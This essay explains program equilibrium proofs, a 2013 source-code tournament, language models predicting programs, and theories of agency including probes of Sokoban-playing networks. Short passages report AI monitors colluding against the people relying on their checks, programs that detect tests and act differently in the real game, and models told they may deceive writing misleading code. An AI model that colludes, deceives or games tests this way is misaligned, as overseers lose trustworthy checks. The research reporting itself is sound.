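DUPOC cooperates only after proving that the other program will. It can recognise a cooperative program however its author wrote it, as long as the proof is short enough. If the proof system is sound, DUPOC never cooperates with a defector.

Searching for a proof by going through texts in alphabetical order takes exponentially longer as k grows, and Oesterheld argues that simulation is more efficient. Critch and colleagues reply that the order of the search doesn't matter to their results. If both programs try the right proof first, they finish almost immediately.

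### Why two suspicious programs cooperate

It isn't obvious what two copies of DUPOC will do. To prove that the second copy cooperates, the first seems to need a proof that the second will find a proof that the first cooperates, and so on without end. No finite proof could contain all of this, so one would expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, who had around five minutes to discuss the question in small groups. About 95% expected defection.

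In fact, both programs cooperate if k is large enough. Let P be the statement "DUPOC cooperates with its copy".

1. Suppose P has a proof of at most k characters. Then DUPOC's search finds it, and DUPOC cooperates. So if P has a short enough proof, P is true.
2. The proof system can establish step 1 by examining the code.
3. Löb's theorem therefore applies to P. Critch had already shown that a version of the theorem holds for proofs of limited length, so for large k, P has a proof of at most k characters.
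4. Both searches find a proof, and both programs cooperate.

The proof avoids the endless chain by using a self-referring statement, as in the proof of Löb's theorem. It also has to include the number k, but writing k takes only about as many characters as k has digits, which is 13 for a trillion. The limit therefore grows much faster than the length of the proof and eventually exceeds it.

Two DUPOCs are also a program equilibrium. Each player gets 2, and neither can get 3 by switching programs, because DUPOC never cooperates with a defector.

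An observer can work through this proof before either program runs and predict that both will cooperate. The observer can also say that either program would have defected if its search had found nothing, because line 3 of the code makes it defect in that case. Neither claim depends on anyone being uncertain about the result.

### Other surprising matches

Critch and colleagues also describe CUPOD, or "cooperate unless proof of defection", which defects only if it finds a proof that the other program will defect against it. For large k, two CUPODs both defect, which is surprising because CUPOD is more lenient than DUPOC and never defects against a program that cooperates with it. The argument is the same as for DUPOC, with the two actions swapped. A short proof that CUPOD defects against its copy would make it defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists, and the search finds it.

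The limit on CUPOD's proof search can change its decision. Against a program that always defects, a CUPOD limited to 10 characters of proof finds nothing, cooperates and gets 0. With a limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, it finds a proof that the other program defects, so it defects too.

Critch and colleagues suspected that DUPOC would defect against CUPOD while CUPOD cooperated, but they couldn't prove it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion* proves it with a symmetry argument:

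1. The paper's proof system treats the two actions alike. If we swap "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof, we get another valid proof of the same length.
2. Swapping the words in DUPOC's code gives CUPOD, and the reverse.
3. If we swap them in both programs, each search succeeds or fails as before, so both actions are reversed.
4. But swapping turns a match between DUPOC and CUPOD into a match between CUPOD and DUPOC, which is the same match. The two programs must therefore act differently from each other.
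5. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

These are the payoffs to the program on the left when k is large:

| | Against DUPOC | Against CUPOD | Against "always cooperate" | Against "always defect" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUPOC | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| CUPOD | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Critch and colleagues think this may apply to human institutions, whose rules outsiders can sometimes inspect. Before an organisation allows such inspection, it should perhaps change its policy from "cooperate unless we are sure they won't" to "cooperate once we are sure they will".

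Even specialists can misjudge these programs. DIMCID, another design by Critch and colleagues, defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program defects". They present it as an easy exercise to show that DIMCID cooperates with a program that always cooperates, but *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion* proves that for large k it defects against every program. If there were a short proof that DIMCID defects, "if I cooperate, the other program defects" would follow trivially, because its first part would be false. DIMCID would find the proof of this conditional and defect. Since a short proof that DIMCID defects would make it defect, Löb's theorem again applies, and DIMCID does defect. It makes the same mistake as the robot that left the $10 note because of a spurious proof.

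The paper proves the outcome of 69 of the 78 possible pairings among 12 programs, counting each program against its copy, and the proofs are checked in Lean. The other nine depend on an open question about how long certain proofs must be. Proving that a search fails may take more characters than the search allows, as with AntiBot, so one program may be unable to prove within the limit that another's search will find nothing.

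### The 2013 tournament

*Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (Mennen, 2013) reports on a competition between such programs. Each of the 21 entries played one round against every other entry, with its opponent's source code as input and 10 seconds to reply. The top three entries, which scored 39, 38 and 36 points, all ignored their opponents' code and acted at random. The winner, by Margaret Sy, was biased towards defecting.

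Opponents that rely on simulation have trouble with random programs, which may cooperate in the simulation and then defect in the actual round. The best reply to a program that ignores your code is always to defect, but you may have to simulate it several times to find out that it is random.

Luck also played a large part. Three entries did nothing but cooperate, and although they behaved identically, they scored 24, 26 and 28. One reader ran the whole tournament another 100 times and published the average scores:

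| Entry | Original score | Average over 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Quinn | 33 | 37.08 |
| selbram | 34 | 36.15 |
| Margaret Sy | 39 | 34.95 |
| BloodyShrimp | 34 | 34.37 |
| So8res (NateBot) | 33 | 32.93 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | 36 | 32.48 |
| rpglover64 | 38 | 32.03 |

The original top three programs came third, sixth and seventh on average. Quinn's program defected against every program except the three that always cooperated. It also waited nine seconds before defecting, so that an opponent that simulated it twice would run out of time. selbram's program was meant to copy opponents that passed a test, but in the original tournament it never cooperated.

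Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, takes the original result as a sign that attempts to analyse the code failed thoroughly. The reruns suggest a milder conclusion, since two elaborate programs, BloodyShrimp's and NateBot, finished slightly ahead of the two that tossed a fair coin. Defecting against nearly everyone still worked better than either approach among these entrants.

In the comments, one reader argued from Rice's theorem that no analysis is guaranteed to reveal anything interesting about an opponent unless the opponent's author wrote it to be easy to analyse. Another replied that a program can still provably cooperate with every program that always cooperates and defect against every program that always defects, by running the opponent once on some fixed input and copying the result. Rice's theorem only rules out a program that cooperates with all the programs that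 always cooperate and no others.

The first reader also suggested letting entrants attach machine-checkable proofs about their own programs. Entrants would then have to write the proofs, which they are usually in the best position to do. They would have a reason to make the effort, since DUPOC cooperates only with programs whose cooperation it can verify.

### Language models as readers

Language models can read code without running it or constructing a formal proof. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested how well they do this on 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all 10 rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

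The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, classified 87.6% of the programs correctly. When the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, it still classified 84.2% correctly, so it wasn't just recognising well-known strategies by name. Some weaker models improved greatly when prompted to reason step by step, with Mistral Small, for example, rising from 40.2% to 79.7%. Programs that used randomness were harder to classify.

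The halting problem doesn't explain these errors, because anyone can find the correct answers by running each program for 10 rounds, as the researchers did. The models' successes, like a proof, show that a reader can often tell what a program will do from its text.

In a second experiment, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each of the 10 trials had 10 stages, and each model could read its opponent's previous program before writing a new one. The researchers told some models to maximise their score, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to use deception where it helped.

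The programs used their opponents' code most at the first stage and much less afterwards. The models that wrote them kept responding to that code, reading it between stages and rewriting their own programs, so the programs had less reading to do. A language model judged that only 9.9% of the later programs showed no reaction to the opponent's previous program. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs grew simpler and often became versions of tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move.

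Only the models with permission to deceive often wrote code designed to mislead its reader. This didn't give them a substantial advantage over their opponents. When the researchers used the scores to simulate a population in which successful types spread, both the honest and the deceptive types could persist in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a coin-collecting game on a grid, the models that simply maximised their score took over.

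In Glass, players write their strategies in ordinary language instead of code, and a language model determines what each strategy implies against another. One player at a time decides whether to share a sum of money equally or keep it all. Among nine strategies, "share if and only if the other would share with me" scored highest and "always take" scored lowest.

When the winning strategy plays against itself, its instructions are consistent with both sharing and taking, so following them doesn't determine which to choose. The language model chose to share. DUPOC reaches the same result by proof. A language model can reach it with strategies that nobody has formalised, though it may misread them.

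### How much a program has to reveal

Most real agents see only part of how another agent works, so *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion* also considers programs that don't receive the other program's code, only probabilities for which program they are facing. The paper is partly about AI systems that are supposed to check one another. If these systems cooperate, they could be colluding against the people who rely on the checks.

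The paper proves that partial information does not change which pure equilibrium outcomes are possible if players can always change what their programs do without changing what the other side sees. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player could then replace a cooperative program with one that defects but looks the same, and the opponent would still cooperate. For the same reason, testing a program on sample inputs provides little protection if the program can distinguish the tests from the actual game.

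The researchers also ran simulations with eight programs, including DUPOC and CUPOD. They measured transparency as the fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removed, from 0 to 1. Each program cooperated if it assigned at least a certain probability, called its caution, to facing an opponent it would cooperate with under full transparency.

When caution was 0.8 and the information was based on how the programs behave, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. When caution was 0.5, the threshold was 0.14, or 0.07 if the information was based on similarities in the programs' code. These figures assume that the proofs needed in two undecided pairings are too long to find. If the proofs are instead assumed to be short enough to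 find, populations still reached full cooperation at high transparency, but there was no single threshold.

Programs with a caution of 1, which cooperated only when they were certain, needed full transparency.

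## Deciders whose workings show no list of options

Line 2 of the first robot's program lists its options, "take $5" and "take $10". A frog's brain has no such line, and neither does a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a great many numbers adjusted by training. An observer who thinks such a system made a decision can look for its options by describing the system in less detail, changing its circumstances and watching what it does, or learning to read its internal states.

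### Describing the system in less detail

In McCarthy's example of a chess program, Martians who follow its electronics arrive at a single move, while the human player may be left with two. McCarthy calls the player's model a nondeterministic approximation. The model leaves more than one move open, but apparently only because the player can't work out which one the program will make. Worley's third demand excludes that kind of uncertainty.

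The philosopher Christian List thinks that a less detailed description can contain real alternatives. List (2012), in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, starts from a standard argument:

1. People act freely only if more than one action is possible for them.
2. If determinism is true, only one action is ever possible for anyone.
3. So if determinism is true, nobody acts freely.

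List accepts the first premise in a demanding form, which requires the alternative to be possible outright. Yudkowsky reads "she could do it" as "she could if she wanted to". List considers this too weak, because it may be true of someone whose obsession prevents her from ever wanting to.

List rejects the second premise. Determinism implies only that one sequence of *physical* events is possible. The argument must also assume that if only one sequence of events is physically possible, only one action is possible for the agent. List denies this because he thinks many different physical states can go with the same psychological state, although two people can't differ psychologically without differing physically.

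A system with four detailed states is enough to show what he has in mind. Suppose Ann is back at the desk with the two notes, and these are the only states that she and the desk can be in:

| Detailed state | Next detailed state | Psychological description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Ann wants money and sees both notes |
| 2 | 4 | Ann wants money and sees both notes |
| 3 | (end) | Ann takes the $10 |
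| 4 | (end) | Ann takes the $5 |

States 1 and 2 differ in the activity of a few brain cells, a difference that no psychological theory describes. In state 2, it leads to a lapse, and she takes the smaller note.

List calls a system deterministic if any two possible histories that are the same up to some moment are also the same afterwards. The detailed histories, 1→3 and 2→4, differ from the start, so the detailed system is deterministic. In the psychological description, both histories start with Ann wanting money and seeing the notes, but they end differently, so that description is indeterministic.

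List also counts an event as possible at a given moment if it happens in at least one possible history that matches the actual one so far. If Ann is in state 1, she physically cannot take the $5, because the only physical history that starts in state 1 ends in state 3. But taking the $5 is possible for her as an agent, because a psychological history that matches hers so far ends with her taking it.

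This calculation doesn't depend on what anyone knows. An observer who knows that Ann is in state 1 gets the same two answers, so List's alternatives formally meet the third demand. The alternatives do depend on how we group the states. If psychologists distinguished state 1 from state 2, the branch would disappear, and if both states led to state 3, there would be no branch either. List therefore needs a reason to prefer the psychological grouping to a more detailed one.

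His reason is that the best guide to what is real in any domain is the best scientific theory of that domain. In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, List gives the example of unemployment, which is real because economists can't do without it, even though it doesn't appear in quantum mechanics. The best theories of human behaviour likewise describe people as having several options. In decision theory, adding an option can change the prediction even if the person never takes it. Economists also distinguish the options open to someone from the "consideration set" that person pays attention to, which suggests that the theory's options are not just ones the person imagines. List accepts that he would have to give up his view if psychologists found a deterministic theory of behaviour.

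### Whether the branches are only discarded information

The obvious objection is that Ann was in state 1, which leads only to the $10. The branch appears because the psychological description leaves out the difference between states 1 and 2. *No Easy Compatibilism* (2025) calls this "only an epistemic limitation" and compares List's model to a video game. A player thinks two outcomes are still open, but the code now running leads to only one. A player who learned this would be right to conclude that there had never been a genuine alternative. The paper also argues that List implicitly gives up the principle, obvious to many people, that what someone can do now depends on the whole actual past and the actual laws of nature.

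Gebharter (2020), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon?*, makes a similar objection with probabilities. In his example, a system starts in one of three physical states, with probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%. The second and third correspond to the same psychological state but lead to different actions. Given that psychological state, the two actions have probabilities of 0.3/0.8 = 37.5% and 0.5/0.8 = 62.5%, so both seem possible. But the system is actually in only one physical state, and if that state has a probability of 1, one action is certain and the other is impossible. Gebharter argues that spreading the probability over several states makes sense only if the question is whether an agent can *feel* free.

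List replies that the critics are just repeating that the system is deterministic when described in detail, which he never denied. His definition of indeterminism at the psychological level doesn't mention physical states, so facts about those states can't contradict it. He also questions whether the most detailed description should settle the matter, since there might be no most detailed description. An endless series of ever more detailed levels, alternately deterministic and indeterministic, is at least coherent.

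The critics are right that Ann could not have taken the $5 with every physical fact held fixed, and List's definition implies this. The dispute is about which facts to hold fixed. List draws on the linguist Angelika Kratzer, who argues that "can" always means "can, in view of" something. A traveller can fly from London to Paris in view of the available transport, but not in view of her bank balance. Neither statement is mistaken or reflects ignorance. For much the same reason, what a man can do in McCarthy's example depends on whether we consider his joints or his nerves.

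Wright (2022), in *Compatibilist Libertarianism*, grants that a system can be deterministic when described in detail and indeterministic when described in outline, but doubts that options of this kind are enough for moral responsibility. Economists need such options to explain what people buy, not to justify blaming anyone. Wright may be right, but we can ask whether Ann made a decision without asking whether she deserves blame for it.

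Branches are so easy to find that they can't identify decisions on their own. A vague enough description of a calculator leaves many answers open, but the calculator doesn't choose among them. List agrees that branching isn't enough, and distinguishes the indeterminism of a random process from that of an agent with several options. An observer therefore still needs a reason to treat the system as an agent.

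### The intentional stance

To take Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" towards a system is to treat it as an agent with beliefs and desires, and to predict that it will do roughly what is rational given them. The alternative is to treat it as a physical mechanism and work out what its parts will do. Dennett counts a system as an agent if the intentional stance is a useful way to predict it.

List illustrates the advantages with two taxi rides, one to Victoria Station and another the next day, with a different driver, to King's Cross. We can easily say that both drivers understood where he wanted to go and had a reason to take him there, but it would be extremely hard to describe what the rides have in common in terms of brain cells and engine parts. In *Agential possibilities*, List (2023) adds that such explanations are comparative. They explain why somebody voted for one party *rather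 than* another, which presupposes that the voter could have chosen either.

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, treats success with the intentional stance as evidence of agency, not as what agency consists in, much as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. He attributes free will to a system if the best explanation of its behaviour treats it as an agent that has alternatives and controls what it does. An agent controls an action if its intention makes the difference, meaning that it would not have acted without the intention and would act the same way in similar circumstances with it.

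On this test, a simple chess computer has no free will. We could say that it considers the legal moves and prefers one, but List thinks we can explain its behaviour equally well by describing it as a rule that assigns a next position to each position. He says the same about a thermostat, and would presumably say it about the first robot, since "takes the largest note" covers everything it does. McCarthy disagrees, because he finds the options in the machine's memory whether or not anyone needs to mention them. List acknowledges that if we have to use the chess computer's scores to state the rule, we may still be describing a choice.

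List would accept that an AI system has free will if it is too complex to explain in practice without attributing beliefs and goals to it. But an explanation that is infeasible for us might be easy for McCarthy's Martians. If a system has options only because its observers can't follow its electronics, the account again depends on the observers' limitations. List's best answer is probably that the Martians could predict both taxi rides atom by atom and still miss what the rides have in common.

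### Testing what a system responds to

An experimenter can also look for evidence of a decision by changing the situation, as in McCarthy's experiment with the ape and the baffles. McCarthy first considers using a single baffle, but then the ape could simply learn which way to push the lever for each of the two settings. With six baffles, an ape that guessed left or right on each of the 32 settings it hadn't trained on would get them all right about once in four billion attempts.

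A good result would therefore not be luck, but it could still come from a shortcut. If each baffle reversed the prize's direction in one position and did nothing in the other, the ape could succeed without picturing the bounces, just by learning whether the number of reversing baffles was odd or even. The experimenter would have to choose baffles for which no simple rule works.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose a similar idea as a definition of an agent, which is roughly a system that would behave differently if its actions affected the world differently. They use this definition to derive a procedure for finding agents in experimental data. Researchers who draw causal graphs of AI systems often just assume which parts are agents, and a wrong assumption can lead to mistakes about safety.

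Suppose an installer miswires a thermostat that should switch the heating on below 20°C, so that "on" starts a cooler instead. The thermostat keeps signalling "on" as the room gets colder. A person using the same switch to keep warm would soon stop pressing it, but the thermostat does not change its response, so it is not an agent by this definition.

The second robot, with its table, also fails, because it still takes the $10 even when doing so brings a $7 fine. The first robot switches to the $5, provided that line 3 includes the fine. A goal-driven robot that aims to have at least $5 in hand also switches, although McCarthy's criterion excluded such robots if they never compared two actions. The new definition needs no list of options, and an experimenter can apply it without opening the machine.

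The verdicts change if we include the people who built the system. If "on" had started a cooler from the beginning, the thermostat's designer would have reversed the switch. If the fine had existed when someone wrote the second robot's table, the row for these notes would probably contain "take $5". The thermostat and its designer together therefore count as an agent, as do the table and its author. Similarly, a system that learns may adapt to a change made before or during its training, but not to one made afterwards.

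*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* argues that this kind of dependence is unavoidable. The observer has to choose more than a boundary, because agency also requires a system to be the source of its own actions, and whether it is depends on which causal variables the observer picks. In some cases, only one of two plausible sets of variables gives a causal model that contains an agent. The paper calls such choices arbitrary.

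That seems too strong for the thermostat. One observer asks what would happen if somebody crossed the wires today, and the other asks what would have happened if "on" had always started a cooler. These are different questions, and neither answer depends on what the observer knows, so the observers have nothing left to disagree about once they specify which change they mean.

### Reading the plans of a trained network

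Tests of behaviour show that a system responds to the effects of its actions, but not how it does so. McCarthy doubts that a frog that sees two flies compares the results of catching each one, but he describes evidence from inside the frog's brain that would change his mind. Suppose that part of the brain responds to the taste of a fly in the frog's mouth, and responds in the same way, but more weakly, when the frog only sees the fly. If the frog saw two flies, had this weaker response to each in turn, and then consistently chose between them according to taste, McCarthy would accept that it was comparing consequences.

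In 2025, two groups of researchers did something similar with neural networks that play Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. The networks learned by trial and error with rewards, and nobody gave them a separate model for predicting the results of their moves.

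The networks' behaviour already suggested that they planned. Networks of this design go over the board several times before each move, and an earlier study had found that they solved 4.7% more levels if they were given the first position ten times before having to act. But a large collection of rules of thumb might have produced the same improvement.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. To look for plans, they asked two questions about each square of an 8 × 8 board: from which direction will the player next step onto it, and in which direction will the player next push a box off it? The answer to each is up, down, left, right or never.

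They then trained probes to predict the answers from the network's internal state. A probe is a formula that scores each answer by multiplying some of the network's stored numbers by fixed weights and adding the results. The main probes used only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for the square in question, so with five possible answers each needed 32 × 5 = 160 weights. The correct answers came from what the network went on to do in 3,000 games. In 1,000 further games, the probes predicted the answers far better than similar probes given only the board.

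The probe needs only these 160 weights, unlike the dictionary that could turn a rock's atoms into a trace, and the same weights work for every square of levels outside its training data. When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' outputs on the board as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. In some levels, the network started with a short route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one before moving the box.

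A stored plan might still have no influence on the moves, like the scores in the decoy program. Bush and colleagues therefore altered the plans inside the network and found that this could steer its moves. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tested another network of the same design in detail. Its memory has 96 channels, each storing one number for every square. The team identified 59 "path channels", where a high number on a square means that a box or the player will move from there in a particular direction.

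To test whether the network relied on these channels, they repeatedly wiped what each one had carried over from earlier steps and let the network recompute it from the board. Wiping all 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while wiping the other 37 channels reduced it by only 10.5%. The number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference, because wiping a random 37 of the path channels still reduced the share by 41.3%.

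The researchers also altered channels to make the network take a different action from the one it was about to take, and measured how often this worked over 10,000 moves:

| Channels altered | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next action, copied to every square | 99.7% |
| Next action, on the player's square | 98.9% |
| Future movements of boxes | 86.3% |
| Future movements of the player | 53.2% |

The first two rows are the least surprising, because changing the next action just before the network acts is much like replacing the first robot's output at line 6. The third row is better evidence of a decision, since those channels contain the route planned for each box. The last figure is low partly because the test included moves where the player was pushing a box, and the player's own route doesn't matter during those moves.

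### How the network settles on a route

Taufeeque and colleagues also worked out much of how the network builds its plans:

1. It marks the first steps of possible paths next to the boxes and the targets.
2. It extends these paths square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The weights that do this encode how each move changes a position. Those for continuing straight on are stronger than those for turning, so paths tend to turn only when something is in the way.
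3. Obstacles produce negative numbers. These spread back along any path that runs into an obstacle and erase its last few steps, which gives another path a chance to develop.
4. Where two paths conflict, the one with the higher numbers suppresses the other.

The researchers tested this description by using it to change what the network could do. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, where paths are fairly short. When they multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, it solved a 40 × 40 level. They found the same kinds of channels and weights in four other networks they had trained separately. The account is incomplete, since they could not work out what 21 of the 96 channels were for.

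The network meets the first half of McCarthy's criterion because it computes possible actions and their consequences, although no line of code specifies this computation. Its paths consist of possible pushes, and the weights that extend the paths compute where each push would leave the box.

It is less clear that the network meets the second half, which requires picking the action whose consequences it prefers. When two paths compete, the one with the higher numbers wins, but nobody has shown that those numbers measure how good the result would be. They partly reflect a bias towards straight lines. Still, a path that runs into a wall loses because of where it leads, so predicted results do affect which path wins. This comparison is cruder than greedy John's comparison of two fortunes, but it can change what the network does.

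Whether the network chooses between routes therefore depends on the level, just as the first robot has nothing to compare when only one note is on the desk. If two paths compete for a box, an observer can point to the losing path in the channels and say that the network could have pushed the box that way. The network still makes a plan and follows it when only one path ever forms, but its memory holds no second route.
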